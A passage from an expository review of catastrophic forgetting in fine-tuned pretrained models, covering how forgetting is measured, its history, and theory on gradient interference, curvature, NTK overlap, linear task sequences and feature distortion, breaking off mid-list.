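# Catastrophic forgetting in fully fine-tuned pretrained models: why training on a sequence of tasks erodes what pretraining built

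## What full fine-tuning changes and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks or knowledge, caused by training it on something new. Much of the current interest in it concerns pretrained models, which developers first train on a huge and varied collection of text or images and then fine-tune, or train further, on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning usually makes the network better at that task, but it can also weaken abilities the developer didn't mean to change, and these losses can build up over a sequence of tasks.

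### What the weights hold and what training does to them

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and pretraining sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters. A language model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the penalty for poor predictions, calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. To get a low loss across a varied corpus, a model almost has to learn a good deal of grammar and fact, which is why *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss as a proxy for general knowledge. This knowledge is mixed together in the weights, so a single weight contributes to answers on many unrelated inputs.

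We can divide the network into two parts, the backbone and the output layer. The backbone's layers turn an input $x$ into features, a vector of numbers $g(x)$ also called a representation. The output layer, $v$, turns those features into scores for classes or possible next tokens. For a single score, the whole network is $f(x) = v^\top g(x)$.

At each gradient step, the training program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The calculation uses only the current batch. *Recall and Learn* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2020) contrasts training on old and new data together, which minimises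 $\lambda L_{new} + (1-\lambda) L_{old}$, with ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises $L_{new}$ alone. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't penalise a step that ruins an old answer, and later training repairs the damage only if the new data happen to require the same ability. Restoring the $L_{old}$ term requires the pretraining data, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, are often inaccessible or too large to use.

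Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) writes the result as $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Phi_0$ is the pretrained weights and $\Delta\Phi$ is the change to them. $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as $\Phi_0$, which is 175 billion for the language model GPT-3. It is the sum of all the training steps taken, and the term "accumulated updates" refers to this sum over many steps and tasks. This is different from gradient accumulation, a batching technique that adds up the gradients of several small batches before taking one step.

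Two alternatives to full fine-tuning limit how the model can change. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only a new output layer, so the features stay the same and restoring the old output layer restores the old answers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 correction to it has 98,304 trainable parameters. Removing the correction restores the original model, but while it is in place it changes the features of both old and new inputs, so LoRA can still cause forgetting.

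### Three losses under one name

The most obvious form of forgetting is a drop in accuracy on an earlier fine-tuning task. For example, a model fine-tuned to classify news articles and then to rate film reviews may now classify news badly. This is easy to measure because the news task already has a test set and a score from before the model was trained on reviews.

Pretrained knowledge is harder to audit because nobody has a list of what the model learned in pretraining, so researchers rely on general benchmarks or the pretraining loss. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the damage can also extend beyond task accuracy to robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour.

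Forgetting can also be measured by accuracy on inputs unlike the new data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) adapted pretrained image models to a task and tested them both on familiar images and on images from a different source or in a different style. Averaged over ten such shifts, full fine-tuning scored 85% on the familiar images and 59% on the unfamiliar ones, while linear probing scored 83% and 66%. The comparison is with another training method because a backbone without an output layer for the task has no earlier score to compare against. In the image models of *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), smaller learning rates reduced the loss of robustness, but once the network had fitted the new data it was still clearly less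 robust than one that had started from a smaller pretraining set.

These losses can occur separately. A model fine-tuned only once has no earlier fine-tuning task to forget, but its general knowledge and its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can both fall, even if it scores well on the new task.

### Task sequences

The standard experiment trains one network on a sequence of tasks, with no data from earlier tasks unless the experimenter mixes some in, which is called replay. The usual upper reference for performance is joint training, in which the same network trains on data from all tasks at once.

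The difficulty of a task sequence depends a good deal on what information comes with each test input. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) distinguishes sequences in which the task is always known, those in which it is unknown but does not affect the answer, and those in which the model must infer it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) illustrates the difference with a network that first learns to tell pianos from guitars, then saxophones from violins. If each test picture is labelled with the pair it belongs to, the network only has to choose between two instruments. Without that label, it must choose among all four, even though it was never trained on pianos and violins in the same phase. This second arrangement is called class-incremental learning.

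The same weights can therefore get very different scores. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, describe the extreme case where each task contains a single class, so revealing the task also reveals the class. A collapse in the class-incremental setting may mean that the network can no longer distinguish a piano from a guitar, or that it still can but now labels both as violins. Figures from different papers may not be comparable if the settings differ.

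### The standard measures

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, record a sequence as a grid, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Take three tasks, A, B and C:

| After training on | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | | |
| B | 70 | 88 | |
| C | 55 | 72 | 86 |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, which is (55 + 72 + 86) / 3 = 71. Forgetting compares scores within each column. Chaudhry and colleagues define it for each task as the network's best score on that task minus its current score, which gives 90 − 55 = 35 points for A and 88 − 72 = 16 for B, a mean of 25.5. The mean excludes task C because the network wasn't trained on any task after it.

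Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure, backward transfer, has the opposite sign and is measured from the score just after training on a task, not from the best score. In this example it is −25.5, the same size as the forgetting score. The two measures differ in size when later training first helps an old task and then harms it. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task that scores 0.7, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as training continues. Forgetting is 0.3 when measured from the peak of 0.8 and 0.2 when measured from the initial 0.7.

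Average accuracy alone can mislead. As van de Ven and colleagues observe, a network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the reverse scores, though the former has forgotten the first task and the latter never learned the second. A forgetting score can also mislead, because a network cannot lose what it never learned. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network from scratch on 20 tasks of rotated handwritten digits. With one pass over each task's data, final accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, they were 0.43 and −0.40. These figures imply that accuracy right after each task averaged about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five, so part of the apparent resistance to forgetting with one pass was weak learning. Training for five passes on shuffled data from all the tasks gave an accuracy of 0.89.

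Forgetting of pretrained knowledge can be measured as the rise in pretraining loss, which is the loss after fine-tuning minus the loss before. This measure detects small shifts in probability long before an answer changes from right to wrong. Bethune and colleagues fully fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and found that pretraining loss rose throughout fine-tuning, even early on, when performance on held-out text from the new domain was still improving. However, a rise in loss does not necessarily mean that the model has lost abilities, because a model that has only adopted a new writing style will also assign lower probabilities to ordinary web text.

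Many studies of language models use benchmark scores instead. *InstructReplay* (2026), for example, defines forgetting as the average decline over five tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, and counts any gain as zero. This prevents an improvement in coding from hiding a decline in mathematics, but it also biases the figure upward, because chance fluctuations count only when they lower a score. Even within one benchmark, newly right answers can cancel newly wrong ones, and *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) finds more forgetting by comparing answers question by question. None of these scores can show whether knowledge has been erased or has only become inaccessible. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between fast suppression of behaviour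 and slow drift in the features.

### From seventeen sums to general-purpose models

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in a small network that had learned 17 sums involving the number one and was then trained on sums involving two. According to French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of new training, to 1% after five more, and to none by the fifteenth round. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990), Ratcliff found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of human memory.

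French treats the result as one case of the trade-off between stability and plasticity, in which a memory has to take in new material without being disrupted by it. Chaudhry and colleagues measure the plasticity side through intransigence, the accuracy that joint training reaches on a new task minus the accuracy that the sequentially trained network reaches on it. Reducing forgetting often increases intransigence.

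Researchers disagree about whether the conflict is inherent. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network which fails on two tasks in sequence can learn both when their examples alternate, so lack of capacity is not the general explanation. Marek and colleagues go further and argue that a model with spare capacity need not lose old abilities to gain new ones, provided the training objective includes some signal about the old data. They fine-tuned small language models on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on text that the models had generated themselves. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. For one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, every gain in one language made the other worse. Developers now train some compact models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so capacity limits may well matter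 in practice, though this comparison involved very small models.

Pretraining made networks more resistant to forgetting. In the early 1990s, Phil Hetherington reported that prior training on similar material could virtually eliminate the interference, a result recorded in French's workshop report *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) confirmed the general direction for modern networks in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, finding that pretrained models forgot less over a task sequence than models of the same design with random starting weights. The pretrained models still forgot, and considerably more on a sequence of 15 diverse language tasks. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), conclusions from networks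 trained from scratch may not carry over to large pretrained ones. Pretraining also gave networks so much more to lose that nobody can retest everything a language model could do before fine-tuning, as McCloskey and Cohen could with their 17 sums.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theoretical analysis can prove that a mechanism must cause forgetting under stated assumptions. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, analyse a network with two linear layers, which is simple enough to follow exactly through training. Measurements are still needed to determine how much of the forgetting in a large, nonlinear model comes from such a mechanism.

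Some experiments measure forgetting by training a model on a controlled sequence of tasks. The experimenter chooses the tasks, their order and the starting weights, so a drop in accuracy between two tests can be attributed to the training between them. These sequences are artificial, with sharp boundaries between tasks and a small set of labels, and the results may depend on the task order. Other experiments compare training methods by keeping the data fixed and varying how the weights may change. They can show that the method affects forgetting, but only if the methods learned the new task equally well, since a method that learns very little will also cause little forgetting.

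Recovery tests measure how little intervention is needed to restore a model's performance on a task it now fails. If retraining restores that performance much faster than a comparable model learns the task for the first time, something must have survived in the weights. Failure to recover is weaker evidence, because a different prompt or retraining set might have worked. In freezing experiments, the researcher holds part of the network fixed during the new training. If forgetting then disappears, change in the frozen part was necessary for it under those conditions, unless the freeze also prevented the network from learning the new task.

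Comparing released models before and after a company trains them further can show that abilities fell in systems people use, with realistic scale and data. The cause is seldom clear from these comparisons, because the developer usually changed several things between versions and may not have disclosed the data.

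## Theory: how a training step for one task alters answers on another

A fine-tuning step on a new task uses none of the old task's data, but it still changes the old task's loss, because both tasks run through the same weights. For a small step the change is easy to calculate. If training moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$, then

$$L_{old}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{old}(\theta) \approx \nabla L_{old}(\theta)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta .$$

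The gradient $\nabla L_{old}$ is how fast the old loss rises as each weight increases. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the old loss's second derivatives and describes its curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The formula is a second-order Taylor expansion, so it omits terms in the cube and higher powers of the distance moved.

### Interference between gradients

Gradient descent on the new task makes the move $\Delta = -\eta \nabla L_{new}$. Substituting this into the expansion gives a change in the old loss of about

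$$-\eta\, \nabla L_{old}^\top \nabla L_{new} + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla L_{new}^\top H\, \nabla L_{new} .$$

When the learning rate $\eta$ is small, a step that lowers the new task's loss usually also lowers the old task's loss if the inner product of the two tasks' gradients is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. The negative case is called gradient interference.

This formula includes the old task's gradient, but the training program computes only $\nabla L_{new}$, so it takes each step regardless of how much that step damages the old task.

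Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested whether the inner product predicts which knowledge a language model loses. They gave multiple-choice questions to five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, fine-tuned each model on the questions it got wrong, and then retested it on the questions it had got right. Among the retested questions with negative inner products, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 49% of the most negative third and 1% of the least negative third. Most of the 20 comparisons showed a similarly large gap, but on medical questions the 3-billion-parameter Llama model forgot 13% and 11%.

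Changing the inner product directly gives stronger evidence about cause. Removing the part of each training step that points along stored old-task gradients makes the inner product zero. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that the remaining change in the old loss is then of order $\eta^2$. When Yang and colleagues applied a projection of this kind to the same Qwen model, it forgot 0.7% of the MMLU questions it had known, against 21% after ordinary fine-tuning, but learned 128 new ones rather than 168. They then tried updating only the weights whose contribution to the inner product was zero or positive, which froze roughly half to three-quarters of all weights. The model learned 168 new questions and forgot none.

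The experimental conditions favoured a first-order account, because the learning rates were at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and both methods used gradients from the same questions later used to measure forgetting. With only some of those questions, Yang and colleagues' own method reduced forgetting by 59% to 82%.

### Curvature at an old minimum

If training on the old task has converged, the gradient term is nearly zero. The gradient of the old loss is zero at a minimum, so the inner product is zero for any new task. *PLATE* (2026), a paper on continual fine-tuning, therefore treats curvature as the main source of forgetting when a well-trained model receives a small update.

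Training on a new task can harm the old one even when the gradient of the old loss is zero. At a minimum, no direction curves downwards, so to second order every move either raises the old loss or leaves it unchanged. After a move of $\Delta$, the old gradient is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the old loss, so another step the same way raises the old loss unless it is flat in that direction. The gradient of an average loss can also be zero because large gradients from single examples cancel out. A step can then raise the loss on some facts and lower it on others while the average hardly changes. Yang and colleagues tracked a selected set of questions, and there was no particular reason to expect their gradients to cancel.

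A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how the damage develops. Let the old loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(4a^2 + 0.1b^2)$, which has its optimum at (0, 0) and curves forty times more sharply along $a$ than along $b$. Let the new loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}((a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2)$, which has its optimum at (1, 1). At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step from the old optimum goes to (0.1, 0.1). The new loss falls from 1 to 0.81, while the old loss rises from 0 to only 0.02. But the old gradient there is (0.4, 0.01) and the new gradient is (−0.9, −0.9), so their inner product is −0.37. The second step is shorter than the first but adds 0.05 to the old loss, more than twice what the first step added. By the time training reaches (1, 1), the old loss is 2.05.

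Nearly all of this damage comes from the change in $a$. A move of the same length along $b$ alone would have raised the old loss by 0.1, and one along $a$ alone by 4. Joint training on the sum of the two losses would settle at about (0.2, 0.91), where the old loss is 0.12 and the new loss is 0.32. It would stop well short of the new optimum along $a$, where the tasks conflict sharply, and only slightly short along $b$.

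Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derived a general limit from the same reasoning:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{max}\,\|\Delta\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction and $\|\Delta\|$ is the distance moved. In the two-weight example the limit is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4, about twice the actual rise.

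The bound assumes that training on the old task reached a minimum and that the weights then stayed close enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for large moves, but they cite evidence that the loss of a network with many spare parameters is almost convex around its minima. Even where the approximation holds, the bound is loose for large networks. The old loss rises by the full bound only if the whole move lies along the most sharply curved direction, and in many dimensions an arbitrary move is nearly perpendicular to any one direction. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements in which the old loss had almost no curvature in most directions. Many moves should therefore raise the old loss very little, but nothing in the new objective steers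 training towards them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the role of curvature on two tasks of handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. They compared ordinary training with settings that favour wide, gently curved minima, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a high learning rate that later decays. The forgetting score was 1.6 when both tasks used the wide-minimum settings and 19.4 when neither did. Using ordinary settings only for the second task gave 4.8, and using them only for the first gave 12.5. The first task's settings had the larger effect, which fits the bound because it depends on the curvature of the old loss. The experiment doesn't isolate curvature, though, because the same settings also kept the weights small, which shortened the distance between the two solutions. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports a clear correlation between curvature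 and forgetting across networks of different sizes, without assuming that the weights stayed near the old minimum.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the quadratic formula more directly on language models with 60 million parameters, fine-tuned on computer code. They put each run's weight change into the formula and compared the result with the measured loss on pretraining text. The two agreed closely at low fine-tuning learning rates. At higher rates the formula increasingly overestimated the loss, which made it a poor guide to the amount of forgetting after large updates. It was also less accurate for models with longer pretraining. Still, curvature gave a rough upper limit on average forgetting in these runs, and pretraining methods that aim for flatter minima reduced the loss.

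### Overlap between tasks

The same reasoning applies to a model's answers, without going through the loss. For a small move, the output on an input $x$ changes by $\phi(x)^\top \Delta$, where $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Suppose that the model's answer to a new example $x'$ is too low by $r$. A gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$ moves the weights by $\eta r \phi(x')$, which changes the answer to an old input $x$ by

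$$\eta\, r\, \phi(x)^\top \phi(x') .$$

The inner product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly training on one input affects the answer to another. If it is zero, a small step on one input does not change the answer to the other. The kernel also explains why old answers can start to move before the old loss changes much. If an old answer was exactly right, a drift of 0.1 raises its squared-error loss by only 0.005.

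Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, extended this calculation from single examples to whole tasks. They assume that $\phi$ stays constant throughout training, as it does in the limit of extremely wide networks. The network then behaves like a linear model of its weights, even though its outputs are still a nonlinear function of the inputs. For each task they stack the vectors $\phi(x)$ into a matrix and find its principal directions, $V$. After one later task, the drift in the old answers is

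$$U_{old}\,\Sigma_{old}\,(V_{old}^\top V_{new})\,M\,\tilde{y} .$$

The rightmost term, $\tilde{y}$, is the residual, the gap between the new task's correct answers and the model's predictions before training on it. $M$ converts that gap into movement along the new task's principal directions. The overlap matrix $V_{old}^\top V_{new}$ keeps only the part of that movement in directions the old task also uses. $\Sigma_{old}$ then scales each direction by its importance to the old answers, and $U_{old}$ distributes the result over the old examples. Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the squared length of this drift. It is zero if the tasks share no directions or if the model already predicts the new task's answers correctly.

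In their experiments with rotated handwritten digits, accuracy on the first task dropped less when there was less overlap. Projecting updates away from directions that the old tasks used cut average forgetting from 30 to 17 points on the rotated digits, and from 23 to 8 on a sequence of small colour photographs. The assumption of a constant kernel was more realistic for the photographs, where the kernel stopped changing after the first task, than for the digits, where it kept changing with every task.

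With several later tasks, the drifts are added before being squared, so one task can cancel or worsen the damage from another. Doan and colleagues also give a simpler bound that adds the squares of the separate drifts. This bound can be too low when the drifts reinforce each other, since two drifts of size 1 in the same direction produce a squared drift of 4, not 2.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use the kernel to predict, before the first step on the new task, how training will change old answers. The prediction is exact, apart from rounding, when training changes only a linear output layer on a frozen backbone, because $\phi(x)$ is then the fixed feature vector. In full fine-tuning, $\phi$ changes as the backbone's weights change, so the prediction is only a local approximation.

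### Repeated tasks in linear regression

For a model that really is linear, the effect of a whole task sequence can be worked out exactly. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a model $f(x) = \theta^\top x$ that learns one regression task after another. They make the following assumptions:

- Each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so many settings of the weights fit it perfectly.
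- At least one setting, $\theta^*$, fits all the tasks at once.
- Gradient descent trains on each task until it fits perfectly, starting from the previous solution and using no old data.
- The data and $\theta^*$ have bounded size, which puts forgetting on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gradient descent then stops at the nearest setting that fits the current task, so training amounts to a geometric projection:

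$$\theta_t - \theta^* = P_t\,(\theta_{t-1} - \theta^*) ,$$

where $P_t$ keeps only the directions that task $t$ leaves free.

In a model with two weights and two tasks, the settings that fit each task form a line, and the two lines cross at $\theta^*$. After the first task, the weights lie on the first line. Training on the second task moves them by the shortest route to the second line, which usually takes them off the first. They are then closer to $\theta^*$, which solves both tasks, but they no longer solve the first. The first task is not forgotten if the lines coincide, because the weights don't need to move, or if the lines cross at right angles, because the shortest route ends at the crossing. For an angle $\alpha$ between the lines, the worst-case forgetting after one pass through both tasks is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2\alpha\,(1 - \cos^2\alpha)$. This peaks at 0.125 when the angle is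 45 degrees, so tasks of intermediate similarity interfere most.

Doan and colleagues concluded that forgetting grows as tasks become more alike. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound in the earlier analysis. The exact formula for drift is consistent with both results, because overlap causes harm only when there is also a residual, and two nearly identical tasks with a common solution leave little residual. Tasks that require different answers to the same inputs have both complete overlap and a large residual, but Evron and colleagues exclude them by assuming a joint solution.

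Repetition reduces forgetting in this model, because each return to a task brings the weights closer to a joint solution. It also changes which pairs of tasks cause the most forgetting. Lines that cross at a small angle cause little forgetting at first, but the weights then approach the crossing slowly. After ten passes through both tasks, the most harmful angle is about 13 degrees, where forgetting has fallen to about 0.009. Evron and colleagues prove that for $T$ tasks in a fixed cycle, forgetting after $k$ rounds of training, each on one task, is at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ once the cycle has repeated more than $T$ times.

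A sequence that visits each task only once has no such protection. Evron and colleagues construct one in which forgetting approaches its maximum of 1 as the number of tasks grows. Neighbouring tasks are so similar that the weights make little progress towards the joint solution, and the last task is nearly perpendicular to most of the earlier ones. This result depends on the order of the tasks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that if the order is random, expected forgetting shrinks as the sequence gets longer, even when no task appears twice. For random sequences that allow repeats, successive proofs have improved the guaranteed rate from $k^{-1/4}$ to $k^{-3/4}$ and then to $1/k$. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gives a simpler proof of the $1/k$ rate that also covers larger step sizes.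 These guarantees need repetition or random order, so they don't apply to a developer who fine-tunes a model once on each of a few chosen tasks. They are also proved for linear models, not deep networks.

### How updates accumulate

Fine-tuning consists of many small steps, and the old loss depends on where they lead in total. Starting from an old minimum, a series of moves $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ raises the old loss by about

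$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Delta_i^\top H \Delta_i + \sum_{i<j} \Delta_i^\top H \Delta_j .$$

Because of the sum over pairs, the total increase in loss differs from the sum of the increases each move would cause separately. Suppose the curvature is $\lambda$ in every direction and each move has length $s$, so that one move raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$. Ten moves in the same direction take the weights ten times as far and raise the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(10s)^2$, or 100 times as much. Ten mutually orthogonal moves take the weights only $\sqrt{10}$ times as far and raise the loss 10 times as much. When the moves are all in the same direction, the tenth raises the loss 19 times as much as the first. The last task in a sequence can therefore look much more destructive than an earlier one that changed the weights by the same amount.

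Orthogonal moves do not reliably keep the old loss low when curvature varies. In the two-weight example, the moves (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and each alone raises the old loss by 2.05. Together they take the weights to (2, 0), where the old loss is 8. If the second move is (−1, 1) instead, the weights end at (0, 2), where the old loss is 0.2.

Lanzillotta and colleagues express the average forgetting after each task as a running total that includes a similar product between the newest update and the earlier ones. If every earlier task was at a minimum and no forgetting has occurred, this product is zero, and only the curvature along the new update matters. Once forgetting has begun, the old losses have a slope at the current weights, so an update of the same size can cause more forgetting or reverse some of it. The derivation holds only while all the solutions in the sequence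 stay close together, which is harder to ensure as the sequence grows.

### How far the local picture reaches

All these results except the linear ones rely on the weights staying near their starting point. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) tests how much such local knowledge can predict. Su and Zhang trained language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In one of their two set-ups, a model learned 320 invented facts and then trained on 128 new ones, usually for 40 steps, while they tracked the margin on 64 of the original facts. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative, so it is negative when the model gets the fact wrong.

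To build a first-order model, they nudged the trainable weights in eight directions at various points during a run and recorded how much each nudge changed the later margins. They used these response coefficients to predict the effect of new combinations of nudges. Across 15 checks on six models, the predicted and measured changes in margin correlated at 0.974 to 0.998.

Su and Zhang preregistered five forecasts of forgetting based on this model, along with criteria for success, and all five failed. One estimated each fact's probability of being forgotten and narrowly missed its target, with an average error of 0.060 against a limit of 0.05. Another predicted that changing the direction of some injected noise would alter the forgetting rate by 0.145, but the measured difference was 0.032. A statistic that had ranked facts by prediction error with a correlation of 0.64 had a correlation of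 only 0.08 on new facts. Runs that had reached identical margins by different routes later developed differently, and a method for predicting how runs would diverge got the amount roughly right but the direction wrong. Yang and colleagues' inner products did separate vulnerable questions from safer ones, but ranking facts by risk requires much less accuracy than forecasting how a run will affect them.

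Su and Zhang attribute the failures largely to how far the weights moved. In Qwen3-0.6B, they had validated the response model for weight changes of up to 0.080, whereas forgetting a typical fact required a change of about 1.4, roughly 18 times as large. They extrapolated the 1.4 figure by dividing the median margin by the median response. But random variation in the updates was enough to move the weights by about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every run left the validated range whether or not the model forgot anything.

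They then looked for facts for which the first-order model could still give a guarantee, using two quantities available before the test runs. The distance $a$ is the smallest gap, during one reference run, between a fact's margin and a boundary just above zero. The coefficient change $R$ limits how far the predicted margin could shift because the response coefficients change during training. If $R$ is smaller than $a$, this shift cannot close the gap, and a probability bound applies to the remainder, $a - R$. Otherwise, the bound guarantees nothing.

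A simplified bound that ignored $R$ certified 81% of the facts that had survived the reference run. It failed on 34 facts in 14 of 112 experimental conditions, and all 34 had $R \ge a$. The complete bound certified only 24% of the facts but held in every condition. The models forgot none of the 1,436 facts with $R < a$ in any test run. Most of the facts with $R \ge a$ also survived, so $R \ge a$ indicates where the first-order model may fail, not which facts will be lost. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern after seeing much of the data. In 43 further conditions, the complete bound always held, and the simplified one failed on only three facts, too few to establish where such failures occur.

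The mathematical guarantee applies to a linear approximation of the margin. The evidence that it holds for real models is experimental and comes only from LoRA with SGD. Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, the effect of a nudge was no longer proportional to its size after about ten steps. Su and Zhang leave full fine-tuning as an open question.

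## Theory and tests: how a new output layer distorts pretrained features

Most of the theory so far assumes that the weights stay close to where they started. Kumar and colleagues drop that assumption but simplify the network to one whose features are a linear function of the input. They follow full fine-tuning from the pretrained weights to the final fit. Their analysis covers a routine situation with image models, where a pretrained backbone has no output layer for the new task's classes, so the developer attaches one with random or zero weights and trains the two together. The early errors come largely from the untrained output layer, but gradient descent corrects them by changing the backbone as well.

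### A model with two linear layers

The model is

$$f(x) = v^\top B x ,$$

where the matrix $B$ computes $k$ features from an input of $d$ numbers and $v$ is the output layer. Correct answers have the same form, $y = v_*^\top B_* x$, so one set of ideal features $B_*$ serves familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Pretraining has produced features $B_0$ close to $B_*$, while $v$ starts at random values or zero. The training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$, and their targets make up the vector $Y$. Both layers follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, on the squared loss $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$.

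The gradient for the backbone is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X .$$

Because $X$ is the last factor, every row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If an input $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$, and the features $Bu$ keep their pretrained values. Features change only in the directions that the training data span, an effect Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

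However, the model uses the same output layer for all inputs. Training adjusts $v$ to suit the changed features, and the model then applies that $v$ to unfamiliar inputs whose features haven't changed. The error would be small if $v$ could reach its ideal value while $B$ stayed fixed, but gradient flow keeps $vv^\top - BB^\top$ constant throughout training. A large change in the output layer therefore forces a change in the backbone.

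### An example with one training point

Suppose a model has two inputs and one feature, so that $B = (b_1, b_2)$ and $v$ is a single number. Let $B$ start at its pretrained value of (1, 1), and let the correct answer to any input be the sum of its two coordinates. The model is then correct on every input if $v = 1$. The training set has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. Because the second coordinate of this input is zero, $b_2$ stays at 1 during training.

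If $v$ starts at 0, training raises both $v$ and $b_1$ until $v b_1 = 1$. The conserved quantity gives a second equation, $b_1^2 - v^2 = 1$. Together they give $v^4 + v^2 = 1$, so $v = 0.786$ and $b_1 = 1.272$. The model now answers the training example perfectly, but its answer to the unseen input (0, 1) is $v b_2 = 0.786$ when it should be 1. The result depends on where $v$ started:

| Starting $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0, 1) |
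|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.817 | 0.550 | 1 | 1.817 |

All three models have zero training loss, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them. The middle row shows the result of linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. With $b_1$ frozen at 1, probing gives $v = 1$, which leaves no error for full fine-tuning to correct.

Stopping early would not help in the other two rows. When $v$ starts at 0 it rises steadily to 0.786, and when it starts at 2 it falls steadily to 1.817, so in both cases the answer to (0, 1) was further from 1 at every earlier moment. Training the output layer faster than the backbone does help. With a learning rate ten times higher for $v$, the conserved quantity becomes $b_1^2 - v^2/10$, and training from 0 ends at $v = 0.957$.

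### The theorem and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues prove that the error on unfamiliar inputs has a lower limit at every moment of full fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{ood}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

Here $w_* = B_*^\top v_*$ is the ideal model written as a single layer. The other quantities are:

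- $\sigma_{min}(\Sigma)$, the average squared size of the unfamiliar inputs in the direction where they are smallest. It must be above zero, so unfamiliar inputs have to reach every direction, including those missing from the training data.
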